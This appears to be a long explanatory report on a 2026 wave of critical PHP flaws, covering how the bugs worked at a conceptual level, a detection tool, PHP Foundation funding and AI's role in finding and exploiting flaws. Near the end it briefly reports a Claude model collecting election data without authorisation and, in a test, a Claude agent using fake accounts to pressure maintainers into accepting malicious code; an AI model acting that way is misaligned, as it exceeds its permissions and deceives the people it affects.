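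An object is a bundle of data with code attached, and some of that code runs automatically. For example, an object that represents a temporary file might delete the file when PHP has finished with the object. An attacker who can create such an object with a different file name could delete a file the website needs. An attacker can sometimes run commands on the server by combining several objects. Researchers call this combination a gadget chain, and it works only if the website's software already contains suitable code.

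Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) quotes PHP's full list of conditions. The server's configuration had to specify `php_binary` or `php_serialize`, the application had to switch to `php` before opening the session, and upload progress had to be on. Servers with the default configuration were safe because they use `php`. Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, said the Foundation did not expect anyone to use the vulnerable combination.

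It is unclear who found the flaw or why PHP published it without an embargo. PHP most likely did so because operators could protect themselves immediately by switching off upload progress. Many had already done this because of PHP2Shell, and Constantin notes that they needed to do nothing more. Keeping the flaw secret would have left everyone else exposed for longer, while dozens of people were already reading the same code.

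PHP left the fix for its next regular release, 27 days after the advisory. That was a long time to leave a public flaw unfixed, and a small business would not have known whether its website switched session formats. Still, the decision seems right, because a second emergency release would have made every operator update again within days to protect a set-up that hardly anyone used and that one setting made safe.

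### The release of 19 November

PHP publicly announced the November release a day in advance. *Alert* (Paločková, 2026), a notice from the Czech research network CESNET, passed on that it would appear between 14:00 and 14:30 UTC. PHP withheld the technical details and version numbers until then, but disclosed that some of the flaws were critical. In October, the severity of that month's flaws had become public through a leak. The deliberate announcement in November gave operators time to prepare and gave attackers little information they could use.

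The fixed versions were 8.2.36, 8.3.37, 8.4.28 and 8.5.13. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) shows that PHP also released version 8.6.0, a major update with new language features, on the same day. Bar (2026), in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities*, counts 17 fixed flaws, seven of them critical:

| Flaw | What went wrong | What an attack needed | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-126714 (phpAfterShell) | An interrupted write left a session file that mixed old and new data | Sessions stored in files, which is the default, and a gadget chain | depthfirst |
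| CVE-2026-115560 | PHP wrote a session in one format and read it in another | A change of format by the application, with upload progress on | Not named |
| CVE-2026-129481 | The October fix for CVE-2026-109619 missed a case in which something interrupts PHP as it closes a session | No special settings listed | Not named |
| CVE-2026-129182 | PHP used a fatal error's backtrace after releasing its memory | PHP 8.5 | Not named |
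| CVE-2026-129474 | PHP used another kind of backtrace after releasing its memory | PHP 8.5, set to record the values passed to each function | Not named |
| CVE-2026-129289 | PHP-FPM could mistake leftover data for a new request | A web server that reuses its connections to PHP-FPM | Not named |
| CVE-2026-129496 | PHP kept the address of timezone data it had released | A warning written to a log file as PHP started | Sebastian Bergmann |

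Bar names only depthfirst, whose researchers reported phpAfterShell, and doesn't say whether anyone used AI to find any of the seven. There is no public evidence that AI found them all.

Six of the seven flaws involve sessions, backtraces or addresses that PHP keeps for too long, all of which featured in the PHP2Shell attacks. The October fix may therefore have drawn researchers to nearby code, though somebody may have reported a few of the flaws before it came out.

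All seven have a severity score of 9.2, the same as the PHP2Shell pair. The score reflects whether an attack needs particular conditions on the target, but not how rare those conditions are. PHP had said in its notice that the critical flaws needed a non-default configuration or an uncommon set-up. Bar advised a routine upgrade, whereas the October advice had been to patch at once or disconnect. Wiz had seen no attacks on the new flaws by the evening of 19 November.

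The release included no fixes for PHP 8.1 or older. Bar lists no official fix for those versions, so a hosting company that had compiled October's source patch for PHP 7.4 was again left without a fix. Security support for PHP 8.2 was due to end in December.

#### The gap in the October fix

Because of CVE-2026-129481, a site with the October fix was still partly exposed to the kind of fault behind CVE-2026-109619. PHP saves and closes a visitor's session at the end of a request. If something interrupted PHP during this step, the worker could still keep an old address and use it later.

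The timing helps explain why the developers missed it. Much of the October fix made PHP wait for a safe point before stopping a request. But closing a session is part of stopping, so PHP is already partway through its clean-up when the interruption comes. The developers had to consider failures during the clean-up as well as during the work before it, and they had to do so in secret, with few people to check their reasoning.

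Arghire accurately calls this "an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell". The October update did block the attacks that the researchers demonstrated, and nobody appears to have shown a working attack through the gap.

#### phpAfterShell

phpAfterShell was probably the most worrying of the seven, because it needed no unusual PHP settings. PHP normally stores each session in a file. When the session changed, PHP wrote the new data over the old without clearing the file first. If the worker stopped partway through writing, the file held the beginning of the new session and the end of the old one.

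Imagine that a whiteboard in the bakery reads "Anna may not open the safe". An assistant starts to overwrite it, letter by letter, with "Anna may now go home", but is called away after the third word. The board now reads "Anna may now open the safe", which nobody meant to write.

An attacker would choose both messages and try to stop the worker at the right moment, for example by making the request run out of memory or time. PHP could then read part of some ordinary text as an object, according to PHP's official description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-126714* (2026). The attack then continues like one on CVE-2026-115560 and needs a gadget chain in the website's software.

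Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, is right about the first half of the attack, since both phpAfterShell and PHP2Shell attacks can begin with an upload and a request that stops at a bad moment. The second half differs in a way that could help attackers. A PHP2Shell exploit has to fit each server's memory layout, whereas phpAfterShell uses a gadget chain, which depends on the website's software. If a popular system contained a suitable chain, the same attack might work on many of its sites. Researchers have published chains for past versions of several popular frameworks, so PHP's assurance about uncommon set-ups applies less well to this flaw than to the others.

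The hard limit added in October couldn't prevent the problem, because ending the process clears its memory but leaves a half-written file on the disk. The next worker then reads that file.

Both phpAfterShell and CVE-2026-115560 also undermine PHP's 2017 decision to stop treating memory faults in unserialize() as security flaws. PHP's session code uses the same underlying code to rebuild stored data, and these two flaws let an attacker influence what it rebuilt. A website could therefore be at risk even if it followed PHP's advice never to pass untrusted input to unserialize().

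Switching off upload progress again blocked the main route, but was only a partial defence because some websites put a visitor's text into the session themselves, for example when they save a half-finished order.

#### A problem for PHP-FPM

CVE-2026-129289 affected only PHP-FPM, which had been the safer choice in October. The web server passes requests to PHP-FPM over a connection, which some operators keep open between requests to save time. If PHP-FPM didn't read all the data in one request, it treated the bytes left in the connection as the start of another request.

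An attacker could hide a complete second request in the leftover bytes. The web server detected only one request, so it didn't apply its rules to the hidden one. For example, if the bakery's server refused outside requests for a script that exports the customer list, an attacker could use the hidden request to reach that script directly through PHP-FPM. According to Bar, attackers could also use the flaw to run their own PHP code.

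This attack doesn't depend on the layout of memory either, so it should be more reliable than PHP2Shell on a server with the right set-up. Operators who couldn't update could configure the web server to open a new connection for each request, which is somewhat slower.

### How Bergmann found CVE-2026-129496

Sebastian Bergmann came across the timezone flaw while testing the rule that PHP must not keep any address in a request's memory after the request ends. Bergmann had built two tools to look for breaches of the rule.

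One tool makes PHP fail at a chosen moment, as if it had reached its memory limit. It can do this at any point from the end of one request to the end of the next, including when PHP is starting or finishing a request and no script is running. It then sends more requests to the same process. In Bergmann's trials, the tool found no case of CVE-2026-109619 without these extra requests.

The other tool is a PHP extension that looks for addresses that should be gone. It works in four steps:

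1. Just before PHP releases a request's memory, the extension notes the position and size of every piece still in use.
2. After the release, it reads through the memory that PHP keeps between requests and reports any value that points into one of those pieces.
3. It uses information stored with the program to name the variable that holds the address.
4. It can then replace each old address with the address of a forbidden area, using a different area for each one. If the next request makes PHP use one of them, the process crashes, and the location of the crash identifies the variable.

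For the builder who leaves a locker number in the van, this is like searching the van every evening for the numbers of lockers the builder has given up, and replacing each one with the number of a different locker that has an alarm. If an alarm goes off the next morning, it shows which note the builder followed.

The last step matters because an old address isn't dangerous if PHP overwrites it before using it. Without this step, a developer could spend days on reports that turn out to be harmless.

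The tools stayed unchanged during the trials in which they distinguished vulnerable versions of PHP from repaired ones, and Bergmann read the code of the October fix only after the last run. This made it harder to adjust the tools, even by accident, until they gave the expected answer. The test was not fully blind, because the advisories had already described the two flaws.

The repaired versions still contained both CVE-2026-129481 and CVE-2026-129496. The extension can report only what a test request has left behind, so a good result on one set of tests doesn't rule out an old address that appears under other conditions.

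About two weeks after the October release, Bergmann ran a test to confirm a known bug. PHP crashed, but in the wrong place, and the extension identified a variable in PHP's date code. The variable held the address of a timezone cache, where PHP keeps timezone data to avoid reloading it.

The official description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-129496* (2026) explains how the address gets there. Suppose the bakery's hosting company has misspelled the timezone in PHP's settings. When PHP starts, it writes a warning to a log file. The warning has to include the time, so PHP creates the timezone cache in temporary memory. PHP releases that memory before the first visitor arrives but keeps the address.

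An attacker can then send a form with too many fields. If this is the first request a worker handles, PHP logs another warning and looks for the timezone data at the old address. A crafted request could crash the worker this way on PHP-FPM, mod_php or CGI. Someone had also shown that the flaw could be used to run code, but only when the relevant memory addresses were known in advance. A real attacker would first have to find them, which had also been one of the hard parts of a PHP2Shell attack.

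Starting a new PHP process for every visitor protected against CVE-2026-109619, but this flaw can exist even then, because the damage happens before the first request. Someone looking for more cases of CVE-2026-109619 would probably have concentrated on what happens between two requests. Bergmann found this flaw because the extension also checks the memory that PHP releases at the end of its start-up.

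The method doesn't depend on AI, since a person worked out the rule and ordinary programs checked it. It is unclear whether Bergmann used a model to help write those programs. Either way, the discovery shows that a person with a good idea about what to test could still find a critical flaw in PHP without having a model search the code for attacks.

### Single bugs and whole classes

Fixing bugs one at a time is quick, and it is often the only choice when attackers are already exploiting one. But similar bugs can remain, like the one Calif found in unserialize(). These remaining bugs are more dangerous now that researchers and attackers can ask a model to look for variants of a published bug.

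A design change can remove many bugs at once, including ones nobody has found. The October fix made such a change to PHP's memory allocator, but it took ten weeks and left a gap.

Bergmann's check takes much less work. Developers still have to fix each fault it finds, but it can find faults in code that nobody suspected. They could also run it on every new version of PHP before release, when mistakes are easiest to correct. That seems very useful for about two weeks of work by someone who wasn't part of the original repair.

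However, the check covers only flaws in which PHP keeps an address for too long, and at most four of the seven critical flaws fixed in November were of that kind. The check could not have caught the other three (phpAfterShell, the clash of session formats and the PHP-FPM flaw) because none of them needs an old address. Developers could write similar rules for those. For example, a session file should contain either the complete old session or the complete new one after an interruption, and a program could test that by stopping PHP at every point during the write.

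## The people who maintain PHP and how they are paid

The developers who wrote the October fix work for the PHP Foundation. In late October 2026 the foundation had one full-time employee, its executive director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Its board members are volunteers. Barron gave these figures in a Reuters interview (The Express Tribune, *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, 2026) and called PHP "incredibly underfunded".

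### Who does the security work

The PHP security team judges reports and chooses fixes, and the Foundation pays some of the team's members. Daubois calls the team small but doesn't give a number. The PHP Foundation (2026) writes in its *Impact and Transparency Report 2025* that it doesn't control decisions about the language. So in 2024 it could pay a developer to work on the memory problem but couldn't order the security team to choose a fix.

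It is unclear how much of the work volunteers do. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) stressed that many people on the security team are unpaid. According to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), the Foundation says the developers it funds do most of the security work, with limited help from volunteers. Both can be true, because volunteers with day jobs may have only a few hours a week for PHP.

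Barnes reported that Volker Dusch credited the October fix to Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub, apparently the contractors Ilija Tovilo, Arnaud Le Blanc and Jakub Zelenka. The Foundation pays all three to work full time, so they could set their other work aside. Dusch said they had to fix every instance of the faulty pattern, because missing one would mean another release. They missed one, which PHP fixed in November.

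In 2025 Tovilo made more changes to PHP's core than any other contractor, and Zelenka led long investigations of security reports and handled the security releases. Much of their usual work presumably had to wait during the ten weeks when they put everything else aside.

Some jobs depend on a single person. Shivam Mathur made 95 percent of the 2025 changes to the tools that build PHP for Windows, and the Foundation says that without him, no one would maintain PHP's Windows version.

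### A budget of less than $800,000

Donors gave the Foundation $730,534 in 2025. About $85,000 of that went to fees, and the Foundation spent $784,376. It says it chose to run the resulting deficit of roughly $139,000 to avoid cutting its technical staff, and that it still has healthy reserves. Even if all the spending had gone to that year's 11 contractors, their pay would have averaged only about $71,000.

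The number of sponsors fell substantially to 536 in 2025, but they gave about 7 percent more in total than the year before. The Foundation saw the drop as a sign that raising money for open-source software was getting harder.

A few large donors provide much of the money. These were the five largest organisations by late October 2026, according to Open Collective's *PHP Foundation*, the public record of the Foundation's accounts:

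| Donor | Total given | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com | $762,500 | December 2021 |
| JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers | $476,670 | November 2021 |
| Sovereign Tech Fund, a German government programme | $214,115 | February 2024 |
| The Linux Foundation | $183,500 | June 2026 |
| Private Packagist, which hosts PHP packages for companies | $90,000 | November 2021 |

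JetBrains was also sponsoring the post of executive director at the end of 2025.

There is no reliable count of the businesses that rely on PHP, but Censys was tracking 42 million PHP services on the internet in October 2026. The Foundation's 2025 spending comes to less than two cents per service.

The bakery's hosting company, which earns money from hundreds of PHP websites, is a more natural sponsor than the bakery itself. The PHP Foundation offers companies membership at $12,000, $24,000 or $100,000 a year. In December 2025, The PHP Foundation (2025) thanked just five sponsors in the top two tiers: Automattic, JetBrains, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, Laravel and GoDaddy.

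After the October release, Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, argued that things could look very different if the governments, hosting companies and large businesses alarmed by the flaws each gave even $50,000 a year. Sixteen such donations would have covered the Foundation's spending in 2025.

Money might have helped with the 2024 fix. Daniel Scherzer, who manages PHP releases, said on the PHP Architect podcast that with unlimited money and time, developers might fix every theoretical vulnerability as a precaution. But the fix also stalled because the team couldn't agree on a design. Robertson (2026), in *Who pays for the next pull request review?*, makes the general point that more hours of review don't settle a design dispute. Robertson, who used to choose which open-source projects GoDaddy funded, including the PHP Foundation, still favours paying for review.

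### What happens to a report

On 14 October, six days before the leak, Daubois described how the security team handles reports. A researcher might, for example, find that a damaged photo crashes PHP and believe an attacker could use this to take over the bakery's server.

1. The researcher fills in a private form on GitHub. The best reports include the shortest script that causes the crash, the PHP version and the operating system. They also explain what an attacker controls and what the attacker would gain. Daubois says reporters most often neglect this last part, although it decides how serious the flaw is.
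2. The team uses Daybreak Red, OpenAI's restricted security model, to help sort the queue. If three other people have reported the same crash in different ways, the model may spot the common cause. It also suggests which reports to read first.
3. A person reads the report and tries to reproduce the crash on the relevant system. The model can help by following the attack through PHP's code and checking whether the claimed harm is realistic.
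4. The person compares the result with PHP's written policy on what counts as a vulnerability. The policy excludes several kinds of problem, such as a website passing a visitor's unchecked text to a database, or a fault that appears only in an unusual build of PHP.
5. If the flaw is real, a person sets its severity and writes or reviews the patch. The team then publishes the fix with an advisory and a CVE number.

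PHP has been able to assign its own CVE numbers since 2019. This helped in 2026, because GitHub, which assigns numbers for many other projects, was taking weeks to review some requests.

If the crash is an ordinary bug, it may still be worth fixing. Developers call such fixes "hardening". Fixing the bug also saves time later by preventing more reports of it.

In the third step, the team tests reports on builds with the memory checker AddressSanitizer. The worst case of CVE-2026-109619 did not appear on such builds, so a genuine report of a similar flaw might look false unless the team also tested it on an ordinary build.

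### 15 vulnerabilities and 106 other reports

Between 1 July and 14 October, the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not describe a vulnerability or could not be reproduced. Together that is about eight a week, with about seven reports closed for every CVE published. The team's workload was higher than these figures show, because it also had a backlog, whose size Daubois doesn't give. It was also dealing with PHP2Shell for most of that time.

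Daubois writes that ruling out a report of unchecked AI output takes as long as confirming a real bug. A person can generate such a report in minutes, and an expert in PHP's engine may then spend an afternoon on it. The team accepts reports from people who used AI to find the bug or write it up, but asks them to reproduce the problem and understand what they are sending.

The same thing is happening outside security. Barron told Reuters that PHP was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, while the number of contributors had not doubled. In 2025 the Foundation's contractors reviewed or commented on 1,685 changes other people proposed to PHP's core. A one-line comment counts the same as a full review, so this number is only a rough measure of the work, but 14 mostly part-time people would struggle to double it.

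AI also saves the team some work. If Daybreak Red saved two hours on each of those eight weekly outcomes, the team would gain 16 hours a week, or two working days. That would help, but it wouldn't be enough to redesign PHP's memory limit.

People still make every decision. According to Daubois, a person tries to reproduce each analysis before the team sends it to the reporter. This limits how much time AI can save, but it seems sensible, because if a model wrongly dismissed a report like Calif's, PHP's maintainers could leave a critical flaw unpatched, believing that somebody had checked it.

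### Release day

Daniel Scherzer told the PHP Architect podcast that he published the code for the October fix at about 6:30 a.m. after four hours' sleep. He had set an alarm for 5 a.m. but woke at 1 a.m. with a headache.

Scherzer had volunteered to publish everything himself. He used three commands to send the changes, which included all four official versions, to three code repositories. If one version had appeared well before the others, attackers could have studied its fix while people on the other versions were still waiting for theirs. The code went out at 13:35 UTC, 25 minutes before the announced time.

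As a release manager, Scherzer had received the fix early, but he did not install it on his own website, which runs on PHP. He said the community had given him access so he could help release PHP, not for personal use.

PHP's developers updated php.net before the announcement because they expected heavy traffic. Joe, a co-host of the podcast who helped with the update, said the new version broke the file listing on PHP's download site. The fault was minor, but it was the kind of side effect that had worried the security team in 2024.

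Other people still had to package the source code so that operators could install it. One of them was Ondřej Surý, who has packaged PHP since version 5. Many servers running Debian or Ubuntu get PHP from his collection of packages. He does this work as a volunteer, and his day job is director of engineering for the domain name system at the Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit.

If the bakery's host uses Surý's packages, it can update hundreds of websites with a few commands. Without the packages, the host would have to compile PHP itself. According to EconoTimes, Surý told The Atlantic that if he had not been available, updating "would take more time" and some administrators would have lacked the skills to do it.

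According to PHP Architect, the two packagers for Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat systems were on holiday that week and interrupted their plans when PHP moved the release forward. Surý was probably one of them. The people who maintain the official PHP images on Docker Hub are volunteers too. The headline of Moren (2026), *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer*, may therefore overstate Surý's share of the work, but a great many servers do depend on him.

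Surý told The Atlantic, in a passage that Moren quotes, that open-source work "sometimes feels like exploitation". He wants the companies that benefit most to pay people for their time, and warns that people will otherwise lose the motivation to continue. More money for the PHP Foundation wouldn't necessarily solve this, because its contractors mainly work on PHP itself and somebody would also have to decide to pay the packagers.

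### What PHP changed

The Foundation had begun to strengthen its security work before Calif reported the flaws. It set up its Ecosystem Security Team under Dusch in May 2026, using the grant from Alpha-Omega. The team helps sort reports, coordinates with other projects and makes PHP more robust. The Foundation took on Daubois in July.

Scherzer joined the Ecosystem Security Team in September to work on the bugs that don't count as vulnerabilities. Barron (2026) explains in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that these bugs were taking up a lot of the maintainers' time. The appointment is short-term, and the Alpha-Omega grant pays for it.

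The security team is also moving from consensus to majority decisions. A majority can choose a fix that everyone knows is imperfect, as the team probably needed to do in 2024. The Foundation's leaders will get involved sooner in difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

This may be the most useful reform, and it costs almost nothing. The risk is that the person who objects to a fix may be the only one who has noticed a problem with it. The team has so few experts in PHP's engine that a majority could be wrong about a technical question.

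The Foundation is also looking for more developers. In *2027 Applications for Contractors are Open*, Barron (2026) lists security first among the work that needs doing. Applicants need experience with C and systems programming, so someone who has built websites in PHP for 20 years might still not qualify. Applications closed on 20 October, the day the flaws leaked, so anyone who decided to apply because of the news was probably too late for that round.

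By about 23 October, Open Collective listed $50,000 from "The Chainguard Team" and $12,000 from Patrick Brunner, both given since the start of the month. The Foundation had just criticised Chainguard for publishing the fix early. Together, the two donations would pay for a little under a month of the Foundation's work at its 2025 rate. The list shows only the largest donors, so there may have been many smaller gifts. It is too soon to tell whether the new donors will give every year.

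On 25 November the Foundation's supporters were still asking for money. PHP Architect's *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* says PHP was ready for PHP2Shell because the Foundation was funded. That is fair for August 2026, when the Foundation could put several people on the problem at once, but it was also paying developers in 2024, and PHP went two years without a fix.

### What the AI companies contribute

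Critics often complain that AI companies send security findings to projects that don't have enough people to deal with them. The companies reply that they also help fix the flaws. OpenAI can point to Patch the Planet, whose engineers write fixes, and to its promise of $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak for defenders with little money.

OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy is about 1,275 times what the PHP Foundation spent in 2025, but the two sums are hard to compare because the subsidy provides access to OpenAI's models, not money to pay contractors. The access probably also costs OpenAI less than its stated value. It is unclear how much of the subsidy has gone to PHP, or whether PHP's use of Daybreak Red counts towards it.

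The access is useful to PHP but doesn't provide what it lacks most, people who know the engine well enough to choose a safe fix. If OpenAI gave the Foundation $1 million in cash, a thousandth of the $1 billion, the Foundation's budget would more than double.

Alpha-Omega's grant is far smaller but probably did more for PHP, because it paid for people. The grant is probably the $183,500 that came from the Linux Foundation, which Alpha-Omega is part of, although Open Collective doesn't say what the money was for. That sum equals nearly a quarter of the PHP Foundation's spending in 2025. The grant's weakness is that it pays for temporary posts. Dusch's post was due to last six months from May, so without an extension it would have ended around the November release. PHP's engine takes years to learn, and few experts will leave a permanent job for a six-month contract.

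The complaint about findings is weakest for PHP2Shell. Calif's report included a small working attack, which made it far more useful than most reports the security team receives, and once the team had seen it, everyone agreed that it was real. Withholding the finding because PHP's team was too small would have left the flaws for somebody else to discover. The many poor reports are a separate problem, since they seem to come mostly from people who use AI models, not from the companies that make them.

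A valid report can take more work than a false alarm, which the team can close in a day. Calif's report took up several developers for ten weeks. OpenAI and Wiz helped during that time, but PHP's own developers wrote the fix, and the Foundation paid them.

The complaint is therefore much stronger about money. In late October, the Foundation's ten largest organisational donors did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Calif or Wiz. Some of them may have given through another body, such as the Linux Foundation. Even so, Private Packagist was fifth on the list after giving PHP $90,000, so any of the large AI companies could have made the top ten for very little money.

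*The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), by the open-source security industry group OpenSSF, argues that funders should pay for expertise, testing, decisions and maintenance as well as audits. One way to follow this advice would be for every company that pays for an audit to also give the project money for repairs before the first report arrives. The project could then hire someone before its maintainers are working through weekends.

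## The dispute over whether flaws are now found faster than they can be fixed

AI has cut the time it takes to find a flaw and build an attack. Developers still have to repair the flaw, distributors have to package the fix, and operators have to install it. The worry is that these steps take about as long as before, so attackers have more time to break in.

### Before and after a fix comes out

If the bakery's hosting company takes six days to install a fix, and attackers need 60 days to turn the published fix into an exploit, the bakery is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the bakery is exposed for four days, even though its host is no slower than before. The bakery would be safe again if the host could install the fix within a day.

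Someone else could also find the flaw before the release, while developers are still working in secret and users have no fix to install. If the chance of this were 5 percent a week, it would come to about 40 percent over the ten weeks that PHP's developers needed. If better AI models doubled the weekly chance, the total would be about 65 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but a long repair becomes riskier as flaws get easier to find.

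The PHP2Shell case gives a time for most of the steps:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Calif finds a first attack | About two days after starting |
| Calif reports an attack to PHP | 12 days after starting |
| PHP's developers release a fix | Ten weeks after the report |
| Attackers break into Palo Alto firewalls | Mostly two to three days after PHP's fix |
| Operators patch about a quarter of exposed PHP services | Six days after PHP's fix |
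| Palo Alto releases all its corrected versions | More than a week after PHP's fix |

The firewalls are a good example of flaws being found faster than they can be fixed, because attackers had a working exploit before some customers had a patch to install. Ordinary websites are a weaker example, because almost nobody had managed to break into one after six days, even though most were still unpatched.

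Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share information about attacks. He says criminals once took months to start using a newly published flaw and can now do it in hours or days (Superpower Daily, 25 October). The attacks on wp2shell in July support this. Wordfence saw attempts within hours of the fix, and Ullrich (2026), in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*, confirmed attacks three days after it.

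Daniel also sees no evidence that attackers are using a larger share of known flaws than the historical rate of about 5 or 6 percent. But if the number of known flaws triples and the share stays the same, the number under attack triples too.

The number of known flaws is growing. Paul Kedrosky's *The Hackening Has Begun* (2026) cites figures showing that roughly half of all known critical flaws were found in 2026.

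Some developers are also fixing far more flaws than they used to. Microsoft's monthly update in October contained more than 1,400 fixes, a record, according to Kershaw (2026) in *This Week In Security*. This suggests that a rich company can increase the number of flaws it fixes, although the total doesn't show how long each one had waited. Open-source projects are finding it harder to do the same. By early November, maintainers had accepted fixes for only about 23 percent of the issues that Trail of Bits had reported through Patch the Planet.

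### Who gains more from AI?

Daniel thinks companies should respond to faster attacks by patching sooner, even if they have less time to test each update. An untested update might break the bakery's order form for a morning, but a break-in could expose its whole customer list. Daniel doesn't want companies to treat every AI finding as an emergency, because many are false or concern software that isn't exposed to the internet.

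This seems right for a web server with a critical flaw, but a hurried fix can also do harm. *Eternal Black October* (Foster, 2026) describes a serious flaw in a widely used Google compression library and notes that a fix for an earlier, undisclosed flaw may have introduced it.

Other experts put more weight on human judgment. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) cites specialists who told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that AI can help defenders debug and examine code but needs human judgment and proper guidance. One contributor to the oss-security mailing list's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) argued that anyone who finds a bug with a model must confirm that it is real and reproduce it before reporting it.

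Anthropic's OSS Scanner has an optional fast track that gives open-source projects findings no person has reviewed, and Anthropic warns that some of them may be wrong. A project could learn of a real flaw sooner this way, but its maintainers would have to check the findings themselves. PHP's security team is already busy ruling out bad reports, so it would have good reason to decline the fast track.

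OpenAI argues that defenders can get a head start if they have strong models before attackers do and use them to fix flaws as well as find them. When it launched Patch the Planet, it wrote that "discovery alone does not protect users". Sabin reported on 21 October that OpenAI also accepts that the abilities behind the PHP find could help attackers build exploits quickly.

OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-source sector, objects that Patch the Planet is the only part of OpenAI's security effort that gives maintainers new abilities. The rest goes to the organisations that use their software. PHP is a partial exception, because its security team also got access to Daybreak Red.

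Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks attackers have the advantage for now. Yang told Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, that AI makes old flaws cheaper to find and exploit, but that defenders have not sped up. Yang thinks this may change if AI learns to install urgent fixes without interrupting a website. Jay Kaplan, head of the security company Synack, argued in Fortune on 27 October that AI multiplies attackers' expertise while defenders are still short of talent.

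There is plenty of evidence that attackers are using AI more. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers becoming "AI agent babysitters" who oversee models carrying out attacks. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by mid-November, widely available tools were helping hackers get into company networks within hours.

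The most systematic count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI:

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI reportedly did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Part of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for AI use. Of the 289 entries since 2023, 201 rely on a single independent publisher. The list also can't show how many attacks defenders prevented with AI. It is good evidence that attackers have changed how they work, but only weakly supports conclusions about whether they have gained more than defenders.

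OpenAI and Yang may both be right, because the advantage depends on when each side starts. Calif could search PHP for as long as it liked before anybody knew the flaws existed. Once the fix was public, an attacker needed one working exploit, but defenders had to update millions of servers.

### "Black October" and "The Hackening"

By the day of PHP's release, people already saw the flaws as part of something larger. Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that it "feels like March 1, 2020 for Cyber", a comparison to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Bored Panda's *AI Agent Swarms Are Hacking "Half The Internet" In "Black October" Phenomenon* quotes him and another account, which claimed that these were the most serious 48 hours in the history of cybersecurity.

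People were using the name "Black October" by 22 October, when Scribner (2026), in *Black October*, credited it to "cyber pros". Heer (2026), in *A.I. Has Made It Easy to Brute Force the Internet*, quoted an article by Jason Koebler of 404 Media that has the phrase in its web address. Two days later the name appeared in a Greek headline, Prifti (2026), *«Μαύρος Οκτώβρης»*, above a warning from experts that AI would find flaws too quickly for anyone to fix them all. Lake credits the name to cybersecurity experts, while The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes people using it in online forums. None of these accounts identifies who coined it, and several people may have thought of it independently.

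The term "The Hackening" is easier to trace. On 24 October, Kedrosky wrote that "some call" the current period by that name and linked to a post with the same title by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. Mowshowitz may well have coined the term, though Kedrosky doesn't say so.

"Black October" refers to a month of incidents, and PHP2Shell is usually the main one. Foster calls it the worst of them, and Lake calls it one of the most significant. "The Hackening" refers to a longer period in which AI exposes weaknesses throughout the world's old software. PHP2Shell is a good example, but Kedrosky's argument relies on totals and wouldn't change much without it.

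Kedrosky's figures also suggest that October was less exceptional than its name implies. By 24 October, the month accounted for 5.2 percent of all critical flaws ever reported. If about half of the total came from 2026, the average month that year accounted for roughly 5 percent. At the same pace, October would have ended about a third above that average, which is high but looks more like part of a steep rise than a sudden disaster.

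### A shared cause or only a shared month?

The published lists of "Black October" incidents differ, and the incidents on them are of very different kinds:

| Incident | What happened | AI's reported part |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Researchers found a way to exploit an old hazard in PHP | Models helped find the flaws and build the attacks |
| Attacks on more than 100 companies | One criminal ran a swarm of AI agents | The agents carried out attacks |
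| A weak certificate key | The secret key behind one of the certificates that protect internet traffic was the number 4 | None |
| Linux flaws | Somebody accidentally posted unfixed flaws to a public mailing list | None |
| AOMEI Backupper | Attackers altered files on the update servers of a backup program | None |
| Georgia's vote counts | A Claude model collected public election data that nobody had asked it for | The model acted without authorisation |

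*Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the attacks on companies. Foster lists the certificate key and the Linux flaws, the Daily Dot describes the AOMEI case, and Lake reports the Georgia case. Anthropic first said that its model had got around a paywall in the Georgia case, but later confirmed that the model had not.

The incidents did not all happen in the same month. The attackers altered AOMEI's files between April and July. Lake's article also covers a July test in which a Claude agent used fake accounts to press the maintainers of an unrelated project to accept malicious code. People learned of these events, or connected them, in October.

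Cheap AI searches can explain PHP2Shell and probably some of the other flaws, and AI agents can explain how one criminal attacked so many companies, but neither explains why somebody used 4 as a secret key. The incidents therefore don't have a single cause, though AI played a part in enough of them that their happening in the same month was not pure coincidence. The PHP scare also made reporters and readers pay attention to incidents they might otherwise have ignored.

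The sceptics mostly object to the alarm and say little about the names. Troy Hunt, who runs a service that tells people whether their passwords have leaked, wrote in *Weekly Update 527* (Hunt, 2026) that the predicted apocalypse had not happened. He also rejected the idea that the emergency response had prevented it, arguing that countless sites "have been left to rot" and that attackers would have broken into them if the flaws had been easy to exploit.

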